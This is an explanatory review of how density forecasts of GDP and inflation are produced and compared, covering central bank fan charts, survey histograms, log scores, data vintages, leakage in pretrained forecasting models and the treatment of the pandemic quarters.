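# Density forecasts of GDP and inflation: comparing models and pooling the results across targets and metrics

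## Density forecasts and why they are compared

A density forecast of GDP growth or inflation gives a probability to every range of values it might take, while a point forecast gives a single value. Suppose two forecasters both expect GDP to grow by 2% next year, but one puts the chance that GDP will shrink at 2% and the other puts it at 15%. Their point forecasts are the same, but a finance ministry deciding how much borrowing room to keep in reserve would act differently on the two density forecasts.

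If both have the familiar bell curve (the normal distribution) in mind, these few numbers settle everything else about their forecasts:

| | Confident forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| Range with a 90% chance of holding the outcome | 0.4% to 3.6% | −1.2% to 5.2% |
| Chance that GDP shrinks | 2% | 15% |
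| Chance that GDP shrinks by more than 1% | 0.1% | 6% |

The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically land from the centre. The cautious forecaster's standard deviation is twice the confident one's. The two forecasts differ by a much larger factor in the tails, the parts far from the centre, where the cautious forecaster thinks a fall of more than 1% is nearly sixty times as likely as the confident one does.

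The density is the height of the curve. Growth can take any value, so the chance of any exact value is zero, and the probability of a range is the area under the curve over that range. For a narrow range, that area is roughly height times width. At 2% the confident forecaster's curve has a height of 0.41 and the cautious one's 0.21, so they put the chance of growth falling in a band a tenth of a point wide around 2% at about 4% and 2%. At −1% the heights are 0.004 and 0.06, and the cautious forecaster's curve is about seventeen times as high.

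A forecaster does not have to use a bell curve. A third forecaster might see an 85% chance of an ordinary year, with growth averaging 2.6%, and a 15% chance of a recession year, with growth averaging −1.4%. Expected growth is again 2% and the chance of recession again 15%, but the distribution has a longer tail on the left than on the right. Its most likely value is also well above 2%. The mean, the median and the most likely value now differ, so "the" point forecast is ambiguous. Some forecasters rule out this kind of skew by assumption. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) treat forecast errors as symmetric around zero, which makes the mean and the median equal. They acknowledge that this is a stringent assumption but defend it because it makes the estimates more stable when there are few past errors.

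### Who publishes densities

The oldest regular source of density forecasts is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which has collected them since 1968 and which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs every quarter. Each participant states the probability that growth or inflation will fall in each of several ranges, such as growth between 0 and 2%, and the answers form a histogram. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since the early years of the euro. These surveys do not record how participants make their forecasts, so an outsider cannot rerun a forecast on other data or find out how much of it was judgement. The wording and layout of the questionnaire also influence the answers. The histograms are not especially accurate either. Becker and colleagues cite several studies in which distributions that researchers built mechanically from the past errors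 of point forecasts did as well as the survey histograms or better.

The Bank of England drew its first fan chart, for inflation, in 1996. A fan chart shows a central path with shaded bands on either side that widen as the forecast extends further ahead, and each vertical slice is a density. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it retire the chart. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to this and other proposals from economists and analysts who follow the Bank. In April 2026, with energy prices in turmoil, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, objected to the move away from fan charts in a speech that June, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the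 fan is still there", because policymakers still face the same spread of outcomes, and that the public may read too much precision into a central line alone.

The Bank of England brought back fan charts in its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), and the November edition (2026) has one each for inflation, GDP growth and unemployment. The Bank sets the width of each fan to match its own forecast errors since 2004, leaving out the pandemic, and expects the outcome to fall inside the fan 90 times in 100. It no longer tilts the fan to show which way the Committee thinks the risks lean. In July, for example, the Committee judged that the risks to inflation were on the upside, but the inflation fan had no upward tilt. Scoring the recent fans therefore tests ranges based on the Bank's past errors and shows little about the Committee's view of the risks.

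The Bank's forecasts are also conditional: they assume that interest rates and energy prices follow the paths that financial markets imply. Taylor, drawing on the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), points out that much of the Bank's largest inflation error, at the end of 2022, came from energy prices that moved off that path after Russia invaded Ukraine. The report was the first of its kind, and the Bank produced it after Bernanke urged it to have staff trace large errors to their sources. A model that must forecast energy prices itself, or do without them, is not quite comparable with the Bank's fan charts.

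Becker and colleagues reviewed the main forecast report of each G7 central bank. They found explicit measures of uncertainty in the reports from Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, a partial measure in Japan's, and none in those from Canada, France and Germany. The Federal Reserve uses a simple band based on the typical error of past forecasts. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the band should contain the outcome about 70% of the time.

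More recent work at central banks focuses on the tail of bad outcomes. Growth-at-risk is the growth rate that the economy has only a small chance, commonly 5%, of falling below. It is 0.4% for the confident forecaster above and −1.2% for the cautious one. It is useful because it can change even when the point forecast does not. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) estimates it with quantile regression, which relates a chosen percentile of the outcome, rather than its average, to current conditions. In its estimates, tighter financial conditions reduce growth in the lower tail in the near term, while global credit growth matters more at longer horizons. For inflation, policymakers worry about the upper tail, which is affected by inflation expectations, oil prices and slack in the economy. The paper also compares its estimates with the Bank of England's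 fan charts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes monthly probabilities for US growth, inflation and unemployment.

### Comparing forecasts out of sample

Many density forecasts are available, and they disagree. One outcome cannot show which is right. A recession next year would not disprove the confident forecast, which gave it a 2% chance. Even ten years without a recession would do little to settle the question, because such a run has about an 82% chance under the confident forecast and still about a 20% chance under the cautious one. Researchers therefore need many forecasts and outcomes to judge densities, and they have to gather them under the same rules for every forecaster.

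Researchers usually compare density forecasts out of sample. The researcher picks a past date, say the end of 2006, estimates every model on the data up to that date and records the density that each produces for the quarters to come. The researcher then moves forward a quarter, adds the new data and repeats, until the forecasts cover a long span of past quarters, called the evaluation window. A strict version uses each date's vintage, the figures as they stood before later revisions. Finally, the researcher compares the densities with the outcomes. Checking how well each model fits the data used to estimate it would be much easier, but it would favour the wrong models, because a flexible model with hundreds of predictors can fit the noise in past data almost perfectly and still forecast next quarter badly.

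Every such comparison needs a target, the variable that the models forecast, and a horizon, the number of quarters ahead they forecast it. Rankings can change with either. For example, a model that uses financial market data to detect early signs of a downturn may forecast growth well one quarter ahead but be no use for forecasting inflation a year ahead.

Comparing density forecasts also requires a benchmark, a simple model against which to measure the rest. In macroeconomics this is usually an autoregression (AR), which predicts a variable from its own recent values. Some variables and some decades are harder to forecast than others, so each model is judged by its gain over the benchmark in the same quarters, calculated as the benchmark's score minus the model's. Simple methods are often hard to beat. Becker and colleagues took the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts for the G7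 countries and put ranges around them based on the size of the IMF's past errors. This method needs no model of the economy, and it performed similarly to or better than more complex time-series models.

### What an average score leaves open

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the density that a forecaster put on the actual outcome, so a lower score is better. Many papers leave out the minus sign, and there a higher score is better. In a year when growth is exactly 2%, the confident forecaster beats the cautious one by about 0.7. In a year when GDP falls by 1%, the confident forecaster loses by about 2.9. One such recession cancels the advantage from four years of 2% growth, so which forecaster has the better average depends heavily on how many recessions fall inside the evaluation window. US data from 2007 to 2019 include one recession.

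Most forecasting studies end with a table of such averages, often with a test of whether the differences could be due to chance. An average includes the failures but doesn't show where they happened or how large they were.

Suppose two models are compared with a benchmark over ten combinations of target and horizon. The first beats the benchmark by 0.1 in every combination. The second beats it by 0.3 in nine and loses by 1.7 in the tenth. Both have an average gain of 0.1, but the second is the better choice for someone who needs one of the nine forecasts and a much worse choice for someone who needs the tenth. The average therefore doesn't show which targets a model works for. It also doesn't show how badly a model fails when it does fail, which matters even for a single target, because the losses may all fall in a few quarters, often those in which people most wanted a good forecast.

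For a user who forecasts hundreds of series every quarter and can tolerate an occasional large error, average accuracy may be close to all that matters. A central bank, however, follows a handful of variables and has to set policy whatever the conditions that quarter. Goulet Coulombe (2026) builds his case on this difference in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*. He argues that institutions are happy to see a model occasionally do far better than expected but cannot tolerate episodes in which it does far worse. A machine-learning model that beats the benchmark by 15% on average but fails badly in the 2008 crisis or the 2022 inflation surge is therefore less useful to them than its average suggests. He treats the gain in each period as an investor would treat the return on an asset, and asks how much risk comes with it.

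He also applies the idea across forecasting problems. This matters to anyone who picks a model from the literature, because published studies tend to focus on the favourable cases. A practitioner will use the model on a different target, at another horizon or in a later period, and needs to know how much its performance varied across the settings where researchers have already tried it.

Neither question is easy to answer. Severe failures are rare by definition, and a short window may contain none, or a single one that determines the result. Goulet Coulombe describes his own figures for the years after the pandemic, which rest on about 13 to 17 quarters, as only suggestive. Pooling results over many targets and horizons provides more evidence, but the same recession affects GDP, unemployment and housing together, so twenty comparisons carry less information than twenty independent ones would.

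The main worked example is a US exercise from *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*, in which Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023) proposed a neural network that forecasts both the mean and the variance of a target. They compared it with models including autoregressions, Bayesian regressions, sums of small decision trees and a recurrent network from Amazon. Each model forecasts five targets (GDP growth, unemployment, consumer price inflation, housing starts and the return on the S&P 500 share index) one and four quarters ahead. There are two evaluation windows, one that stops before the pandemic and another that runs to the end of 2022, which makes twenty combinations, or cells. In 2026 Goulet Coulombe pooled the twenty cells in a meta-analysis, once for the point forecasts and once for the densities.

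## Designing the forecasting exercise

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues took their data from FRED-QD, a database of quarterly US series that the economists Michael McCracken and Serena Ng assembled. Their main choices were these:

| Choice | The five-target exercise |
|---|---|
| Data | 248 quarterly US series, 1960 to 2022 |
| Targets | GDP growth, change in the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, growth in housing starts, return on the S&P 500 |
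| Horizons | One and four quarters, forecast directly |
| Predictors | Two lags of every series, plus 100 linear trends |
| Estimation | Expanding window |
| Re-estimation | Every two years for neural networks, every quarter for the other models |
| Benchmark for point forecasts | Autoregression with constant variance |
| Benchmark for densities | Autoregression with stochastic volatility, meaning that the typical size of shocks drifts over time |
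| Evaluation windows | 2007–2019 (52 quarters) and 2007–2022 (64 quarters) |
| Pandemic | 2020 left out for GDP and unemployment |

Another team could reasonably have chosen differently in almost every row, and several of these choices can change which model wins.

### What to forecast, and how far ahead

US GDP is several times what it was in 1960, and a model estimated on its level would mostly capture the trend. Researchers therefore convert such series into growth rates or changes, which are roughly stationary, meaning that their mean and variance stay about the same over time.

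The conversion also determines what the density describes. A density forecast of next quarter's change in unemployment gives one for next quarter's rate, because the forecaster knows today's rate and can add the change to it. But the rate a year ahead depends on the sum of four quarterly changes, and a density for the last change alone doesn't give a density for that sum.

Some models also forecast poorly after the conversion. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) compared several models on monthly US data, including a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which predicts every variable from the past values of all of them and pulls the coefficients towards simple values. For the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers, the BVAR's root mean squared error (RMSE) one month ahead was 56% larger than the benchmark's. Earlier studies had found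 that such models forecast this rate much better. Carriero and colleagues attribute the difference to the conversion, which turns the interest rate into its monthly change.

Changing only the forecast horizon can change which method is best. Goulet Coulombe ran a separate exercise on point forecasts of four US variables, with the Survey of Professional Forecasters among the competitors. For GDP growth in 2007–2019, the best method one quarter ahead was kernel ridge regression, which allows for nonlinear relationships. Its mean squared error was 29% lower than the benchmark's, but two quarters ahead it was 9% higher. At that horizon the survey and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best, each with an error 13% below the benchmark's. Four quarters ahead, TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, did best with a 16% reduction, compared with 14% for the survey. With about fifty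 quarters of data, a two-point lead means little, but the change in kernel ridge regression's performance between one and two quarters ahead is large.

Forecasts more than one quarter ahead can be iterated or direct. An iterated forecast feeds a one-quarter model's predictions back into it until it reaches the horizon. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, linking today's predictors to the outcome at, say, four quarters ahead. Iterating uses the data more efficiently if the one-quarter model is right, but small errors compound if it is wrong. It also requires forecasting every predictor along the way, which is awkward with 248 of them and is one reason machine-learning exercises usually forecast directly.

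With iteration, the researcher builds the density by simulating thousands of paths and measuring the spread of their endpoints. Direct forecasting instead requires estimating the spread from past errors at the same horizon. These errors overlap in time, so a shock that spoils one four-quarter forecast usually spoils its neighbours too, and sixty errors give less information about the spread than sixty non-overlapping ones would.

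Exercises often mix iterated and direct forecasts. Carriero and colleagues iterated their BVAR but forecast directly with their factor model, which summarises the whole dataset in a few common movements. The BVAR fell further behind the benchmark as the horizon grew, as one would expect if its errors compounded. However, the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of iterating.

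### Estimation, benchmark and window

With an expanding window, the researcher adds the latest quarters for each new estimate and keeps all the earlier data. A rolling window also drops the oldest quarters, which helps if the economy has changed but leaves less data to estimate from. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues kept all the data and added the 100 linear trends so that relationships could drift slowly.

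The choice of estimation window affects the benchmark as well as the competing models. In Goulet Coulombe's four-variable exercise, the autoregression for inflation used an expanding window that reached back to the 1970s, when inflation was high and persistent. It therefore forecast unusually well during the inflation surge after 2021, and only one competing model, a version of the Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN), beat it on average. A twenty-year rolling window would have contained no comparable episode, and the benchmark would probably have been easier to beat.

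Neural networks are slow to estimate, and the HNN averages 1,000 runs. Re-estimating only every two years keeps the exercise feasible, but it puts the networks at a disadvantage against models that the researchers update every quarter. A network may forecast the end of 2008 with parameters estimated before the crisis, although the latest data still enter as inputs. This schedule makes a win by a network somewhat more convincing, and it may partly explain a loss.

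The benchmark for density forecasts needs a variance that can change over time. An autoregression with constant variance would give almost the same range in the calm of 2006 as in late 2008, and most serious competitors would beat it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues estimated both this model and an autoregression with GARCH errors, in which recent large errors raise the variance. They report the better of the two for each target in their tables.

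Whether a model beats its benchmark can depend on the evaluation window. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) tests a method that combines small decision trees with simple linear terms. For unemployment one quarter ahead, its RMSE was 33% below the autoregression's in 2007–2019. After the pandemic, the linear terms made the forecasts worse, because indicators such as the production of nondurable materials pointed to a recession after the 2022 interest rate rises and none came. In the paper's four-variable exercise, the method's RMSE was 39% above the benchmark's in those years, and TabPFN was the only competitor that still beat the benchmark.

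The five-target exercise uses two windows, 2007–2019 and 2007–2022, so the 52 quarters up to 2019 count in both. These dates appear in the headings of the results tables and in the original slides. One passage in the appendix to the 2026 meta-analysis gives different dates, but those match the four-variable exercise in the same paper.

### Data revisions

A forecaster at the end of 2008 did not have the figures that a researcher can download today, because statistical agencies publish a first estimate of quarterly GDP within weeks and then revise it repeatedly as better data arrive. Carriero and colleagues cite research finding that revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annualised rate.

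Final data make a model look more accurate than it would have been in real time, because they describe the economy at each past date better than the data available then. Some of the improvement comes from information that agencies collected only later. The effect can be large. Carriero and colleagues cite Ghysels and co-authors, who found that economic data predict bond returns much less well when researchers use the figures available at the time.

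Final data can also make a density too narrow. Part of a live forecaster's error comes from misjudging the current state of the economy, and the past errors of a model estimated on revised data include little of this. Agencies revise GDP and its components but not share prices or interest rates, so final data help a model that relies on GDP and its components more than one that relies on financial markets.

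The descriptions of the five-target exercise mention a single dataset that runs to the end of 2022, and no data vintages. Its forecasts for 2008 therefore probably use revised figures that were not available at the time. The same seems to be true of the four-variable exercise, where it matters more because the participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had only the data available when they made their forecasts. If the models did use revised data, the survey's strong results are more impressive.

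A researcher can avoid the problem by using vintages, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives in ALFRED. The researcher then has to choose which vintage counts as the outcome. The first release is noisy, while today's figure may reflect changes that no forecaster was trying to predict. Carriero and colleagues score each forecast against the figure published about six months after the target date.

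### Leakage in pretrained models

Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, make it harder to run a valid test on past data. A developer trains one neural network on a large collection of series from many fields, and users apply it to their own series, often without further estimation. Chronos-2, one of the strongest, has 120 million parameters.

A pretrained model's training data may already include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. If the data include US inflation in 2021, the model's "forecast" of 2021 from data up to 2020 may be partly recalled from training. Carriero and colleagues call this temporal contamination. They also describe revision bias, in which a model trained on revised data learns relationships that no forecaster could have observed in real time. Cutting off the input data at the right date removes neither problem, because the information is already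 in the model's parameters. Retraining the model for every past date would remove both, but this is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

MACROCAST is small enough to make this practical. It has about one million parameters, and Carriero and colleagues train it in two stages:

1. They pretrain it once on about ten million simulated series, with trends, cycles, spikes and sudden breaks. No real data enter at this stage, so the model cannot have met any outcome. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor.
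2. For each month in the test they take the vintage from that date, estimate several standard economic models on it and simulate new data from them. They add panels that splice together random stretches of the vintage itself. They then adjust the pretrained model on the resulting 2,100 panels, which takes about nine minutes.

The second stage uses real data, but the spliced panels are built from vintages, so they contain only what a forecaster could have had at the time. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge two small departures from a pure real-time test. The rules for transforming each series came from work on the full revised sample, and other researchers designed the simulators used in pretraining. Someone who builds a forecasting model in 2026 also knows what happened in 2008, and no choice of training data can remove that knowledge.

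They tested MACROCAST on 123 monthly series from FRED-MD, the monthly counterpart of FRED-QD, with vintages from August 1999 to December 2024 and horizons of up to twelve months. The benchmark was an autoregression with one lag. The table shows the median across the series of each model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, so a figure below 1 means that the model did better:

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
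|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai2-Small (pretrained) | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST's typical gain over the benchmark was only about 3% one month ahead and almost nothing twelve months ahead, but it beat the benchmark for 86% of the series at the shorter horizon and about 75% at the longer one. Its best result among the headline series was for payroll employment, where its RMSE one month ahead was 25% below the benchmark's. For the federal funds rate, it did well in 2008–2009 and badly in 2022–2023, when the rate rose steadily and the simple autoregression followed the rise closely.

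Chronos-2 was clearly better for housing, with a median ratio of 0.762 at twelve months against MACROCAST's 0.921. The lead may come from its broader training data or from leakage, and the comparison can't separate the two. The benchmark, an autoregression with one lag, follows the slow swings in housing poorly, which makes every model's gain look larger at long horizons.

These results cover only point forecasts. MACROCAST produces nine quantiles for each forecast, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, but Carriero and colleagues score only the median. The quantiles also don't determine the shape of the outer tails, so a log score would need extra assumptions there. The exercise is a good example of how to handle vintages and leakage, but it doesn't show whether MACROCAST's densities are good.

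### The pandemic quarters

The treatment of 2020 affects density scores far more than point forecasts. Suppose the confident and cautious forecasters from the introduction expect the same growth, with standard deviations rounded to 1 and 2 points, and growth comes out ten points lower. Their point forecasts are equally wrong, but the confident forecaster's log score is about 37 nats lower (a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms). Even if the confident forecaster's density were exactly right in the other 63 quarters of a 64-quarter window, it would gain only about 0.3 nats a quarter on average, or 20 in all, and its total score would still be lower.

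*Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) compares two models' estimates of current-quarter GDP growth in European countries. The more flexible model, which uses decision trees, gradually extended its lead until 2019, and in most cases the lead then jumped in 2020. For estimates made in the first month of each quarter, the lead in France jumped in the first quarter of 2020 and fell back in the second.

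Extreme outcomes can also distort the calculation of the score. For many Bayesian models, researchers compute the density at the outcome by averaging over thousands of simulated parameter values. If the outcome is far out in the tail, a handful of those values determine the average. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that the estimated score then varies widely from run to run and makes the model look worse than it is, sometimes by enough to change the ranking of models. Using more simulated values reduces the error. Their proposed method subtracts the log probability the model assigns to the estimation sample from the log probability it assigns to the full sample, which avoids scoring outcomes one at a time.

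Many researchers drop 2020 from the estimation data, from the quarters they score, or from both, and these choices have different consequences.

Leaving the pandemic period out of estimation stops a few extreme quarters from distorting the coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, conclude that this may be acceptable for estimating parameters but not for forecasting, because the model may then understate uncertainty. Similarly, the models in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) give an outlier a higher density if the estimation sample contains similar ones, and models that cannot capture outliers underestimate the chance of extreme events. A compromise is to keep the period but replace the worst figures. The code that accompanies *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member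 countries* (2024) can treat real-economy series as missing in 2020 and 2021 and fill them in from prices and financial data, or leave them as they are. The paper warns against treating the pandemic as a set of isolated outliers, since it hit most series at once and some of the movement was economic.

Leaving 2020 out of the scoring is reasonable because no model estimated on data up to 2019 could have foreseen lockdowns, and including those quarters may show little except which model happened to have the widest density. But dropping quarters because of their outcomes favours narrow densities, since the few extreme quarters in a sample are the ones that test the tails.

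Carriero and colleagues drop only forecasts for the first half of 2020, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues drop the whole year, but only for GDP and unemployment. Inflation, housing starts and share returns keep all 64 quarters in the long window, so the five targets are not all evaluated on the same quarters. For GDP and unemployment, the long window adds only 2021 and 2022, which were still hard enough to forecast that some models' density scores collapsed. Publishing the scores both with and without 2020 would have let readers judge how much the missing year matters.

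## How the competing models produce a density

Most of the models in these comparisons build a density from a centre and a width. They treat the outcome as

outcome = centre + width × shock

where the shock is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The centre is the point forecast and the width is the standard deviation. The eight competitors in the five-target exercise of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues arrive at these two numbers in different ways:

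| Model | Source of the centre | Source of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with GARCH | The target's last two values | The size of recent errors |
| Autoregression with stochastic volatility | The target's own past values | A hidden variance that drifts over time |
| Bayesian linear regression | Hundreds of predictors, with coefficients pulled towards zero | A hidden variance that drifts over time |
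| BART | 250 small decision trees | A hidden variance that drifts over time |
| Neural network with GARCH | A neural network | The size of recent held-out errors |
| Neural network with stochastic volatility | The same neural network | A hidden variance fitted to held-out errors |
| DeepAR | A recurrent neural network | The same recurrent network |
| HNN | One branch of a neural network | Another branch of that network |

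### Autoregressions with a changing variance

GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) updates the variance every quarter from the latest error:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α ε²ₜ + β σ²ₜ

Here εₜ is the latest forecast error, σ²ₜ is the variance the model had assigned to that quarter, and ω, α and β are constants estimated from past data. The older ARCH model has no β term and uses only a fixed number of past squared errors.

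Suppose ω is 0.1, α is 0.3 and β is 0.6. In ordinary times the variance is around 0.1 / (1 − 0.3 − 0.6) = 1. If GDP growth then comes out four points below the forecast, the next quarter's variance is 0.1 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.5, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.3. After that, the variance's excess over 1 shrinks by a tenth each quarter on average, so it takes between six and seven quarters to halve. The wider densities help if more large errors follow, as they often do in a recession, but the density for the quarter of the first large error still had a standard deviation of 1.

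Stochastic volatility gives the variance a process of its own. It works with h, the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance itself positive:

yₜ = mₜ + exp(hₜ/2) εₜ

hₜ₊₁ = μ + φ (hₜ − μ) + ηₜ

In the first line, mₜ is the centre and εₜ is a standard normal shock. In the second, μ is the long-run level of the log-variance, φ measures how slowly the log-variance returns to that level, and ηₜ is a separate shock that moves volatility. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, apply this process to 20 quarterly US series. Their prior for φ has a mean of 0.86. At that value, a rise in the log-variance takes between four and five quarters to halve.

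Given its parameters, a GARCH model computes the next variance exactly from past errors. In a stochastic volatility model, volatility is unobserved and has to be inferred. A single large error could be an unlucky draw from an unchanged distribution or the start of a turbulent period. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation that draws thousands of combinations of parameters and volatility paths, drawing the more plausible ones more often. Each draw gives one normal curve, and the density forecast is the average of these curves.

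Averaging normal curves with different standard deviations fattens the tails. If half of the draws have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 2, the chance of an outcome more than five points below the centre is about 0.31%, compared with 0.08% under a single normal curve with the same overall variance. This gives stochastic volatility models some protection against surprises that a GARCH model with normal shocks lacks, though GARCH with heavier-tailed shocks would have similar protection.

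Neither stochastic volatility nor GARCH can predict when a calm period will end. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe stochastic volatility as essentially fitting a trend through past squared errors, and GARCH only propagates past shocks. In the equation for h, η can raise volatility without a large error, but the forecaster learns of the rise only when the errors grow.

### Linear models with many predictors

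In a vector autoregression, each variable depends on the past values of all the variables, so the number of coefficients grows quickly as variables are added. The model of Hiraki and colleagues has 20 variables and four lags, which gives 80 lag coefficients in each equation and 1,600 in all. With 259 quarters of data, ordinary least squares would fit a good deal of noise. A Bayesian version, or BVAR, therefore starts from a prior distribution for each coefficient and updates it with the data.

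The usual choice is the Minnesota prior. It sets the prior variance of the coefficient on a variable's own value ℓ quarters ago to π₁/ℓ², so the prior standard deviation on the fourth lag is a quarter of that on the first. For the lags of other variables, it multiplies the variance by π₂, a second constant, and adjusts for differences in scale. A very small π₁ holds every coefficient at its prior mean, and a large one brings the estimates close to least squares. Hiraki and colleagues estimate π₁ and π₂ along with the rest of the model.

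For each simulated path of an iterated forecast, the researcher draws one set of coefficients and volatilities from the MCMC output and then a random shock for every quarter. The spread of the paths therefore reflects both the shocks and the uncertainty about the coefficients and current volatility. Macroeconomists often add stochastic volatility to a BVAR for the same reason they add it to the autoregressive benchmark.

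Hiraki and colleagues link the 20 series through three common factors, each with its own changing volatility, so turbulence that starts in one part of the economy can widen the densities for the rest. Volatility also enters the centre of the forecast, so a more uncertain quarter can also have lower expected growth. The draws with the widest curves then have the lowest centres, and the average of all the curves has a longer left tail even though the shocks are normal. The computation is heavy, with 170,000 draws kept after the first 30,000 were discarded.

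The Bayesian linear regression in the five-target exercise uses a separate equation for each target and horizon. With lags and trends, each equation has 596 predictors but fewer than 190 quarters of data at the first forecast date. The model's Normal-Gamma prior shrinks all the coefficients towards zero by a common amount, but shrinks individual ones less where the data strongly support them. The Minnesota prior instead shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more by design. The width of the forecast density comes from stochastic volatility and from the spread of the 10,000 posterior draws kept after burn-in.

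### Regression trees with stochastic volatility

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) can capture relationships that a linear equation would miss, for example that a rise in oil prices matters only when inflation is already high. A decision tree splits past quarters into groups with a few yes-or-no questions and assigns a number to each group. BART adds up many such trees. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), which has the same three authors as *MACROCAST*, had already used the method. Its BART forecast is the sum of a constant, a linear function of the target's own lags, and 250 trees that use all the other series.

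A prior keeps each tree shallow and the values at its ends small, so that each tree explains only a little. The simulation redraws the trees one at a time, fitting each to what the other 249 leave unexplained. Many rounds of this produce a large collection of tree sums, each giving a slightly different forecast. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) stores all of these draws and scores them as a density.

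Trees barely extrapolate beyond past data, a weakness that matters for the tails. The forecast at the end of each branch comes from the past quarters in that group, so an oil price at twice its previous record falls in the same group as the record and produces nearly the same forecast. A linear model would extrapolate, which could make the forecast better or worse.

The sum of trees determines only the centre of the density, so most of the width has to come from another part of the model. In *Inference in Bayesian Additive Vector Autoregressive Tree Models*, Huber and Rossini (2020) put the trees inside a vector autoregression and add stochastic volatility because they regard a changing variance as key to precise density forecasts. The BART model in the five-target exercise also includes stochastic volatility. The trees still affect the width, though. If they follow past data too closely,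 they leave small errors, and the variance estimated from them will be small too. The prior on the trees is the main safeguard against this overfitting.

### Reacting to errors and anticipating them

All the widths described so far depend on past errors. Suppose credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, jump as they did in the summer of 2007, while forecasts of GDP growth are still accurate. A GARCH or stochastic volatility model will keep its density narrow because there are no large errors to react to. A model whose width depends directly on credit spreads could widen its density at once. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the first kind of volatility forecast reactive and the second proactive.

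How well a model can anticipate volatility depends on how reliably leading indicators have moved before past bouts of it. There were only seven US recessions between 1960 and 2006, and they did not all start the same way. Doubling the forecast standard deviation when the true one has not changed worsens the log score by 0.32 nats a quarter on average, while leaving it unchanged when the true one has doubled worsens the score by 0.81. An indicator can therefore give a fair number of false alarms and still be worth using.

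### Quantile regression and pretrained models

Quantile regression is the simplest way to let indicators move the width. It drops the formula of a centre plus a scaled shock and estimates chosen percentiles of the outcome one by one. For a percentile τ, an estimate q and an outcome y, it minimises the pinball loss:

loss = τ (y − q) if the outcome is above the estimate, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

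For the 5th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for each point by which growth falls below the estimate and 0.05 for each point by which it exceeds the estimate. A slightly higher estimate increases the loss in quarters when growth is below it and reduces the loss in quarters when growth is above it. These two effects balance when growth is below the estimate in 5% of quarters, which is the definition of the 5th percentile. Adding predictors to the equation lets the estimated percentile vary with current conditions.

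Quantile regression estimates separate coefficients for each percentile, so tighter credit can pull down the 5th percentile of growth and leave the 95th where it was. The median gives the centre of the density, and the gap between the upper and lower percentiles gives its width. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, used this approach to forecast US unemployment one month ahead from a large set of predictors, with a neural network for each percentile and a penalty on large coefficients. They found that the risk of bad outcomes varied a lot over time while the risk of good ones barely changed, a pattern that a symmetric density cannot reproduce. The penalty was essential, but allowing for nonlinear relationships added little.

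Quarterly data make the method harder to use. In a sample of 188 quarters, only about nine lie below the 5th percentile, so the percentile's estimated response to credit conditions depends on a handful of recessions. Percentiles estimated separately can also cross, with the 5th above the 10th, and the forecaster then has to sort or smooth them.

MACROCAST produces nine percentiles, which are not yet a density. Pretrained models like it derive both the median and the spread from patterns learned from their training series, and they have no variance equation.

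The way a forecaster fills in the missing tails can change the log score a great deal. The confident forecaster from the introduction has a normal curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.97. Replacing everything below the 10th percentile with an exponential tail that starts at the same height and holds the same 10% of probability leaves all nine percentiles unchanged. If GDP then falls by 3%, the density at the outcome is nearly 300 times as high with the exponential tail, which improves the log score by 5.7 nats.

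### Survey histograms

A survey histogram also leaves part of the density unspecified. Suppose a participant in the Survey of Professional Forecasters gives a 15% chance that growth will be below zero, 35% that it will be between 0 and 2%, 35% that it will be between 2 and 4%, and 15% that it will be higher. The cautious forecaster's normal curve from the introduction fits these answers almost exactly, but so would many other curves, because the outer ranges are open-ended. Researchers usually fit a smooth distribution to the histogram, and the shape they assume determines how much probability the density gives to severe recessions.

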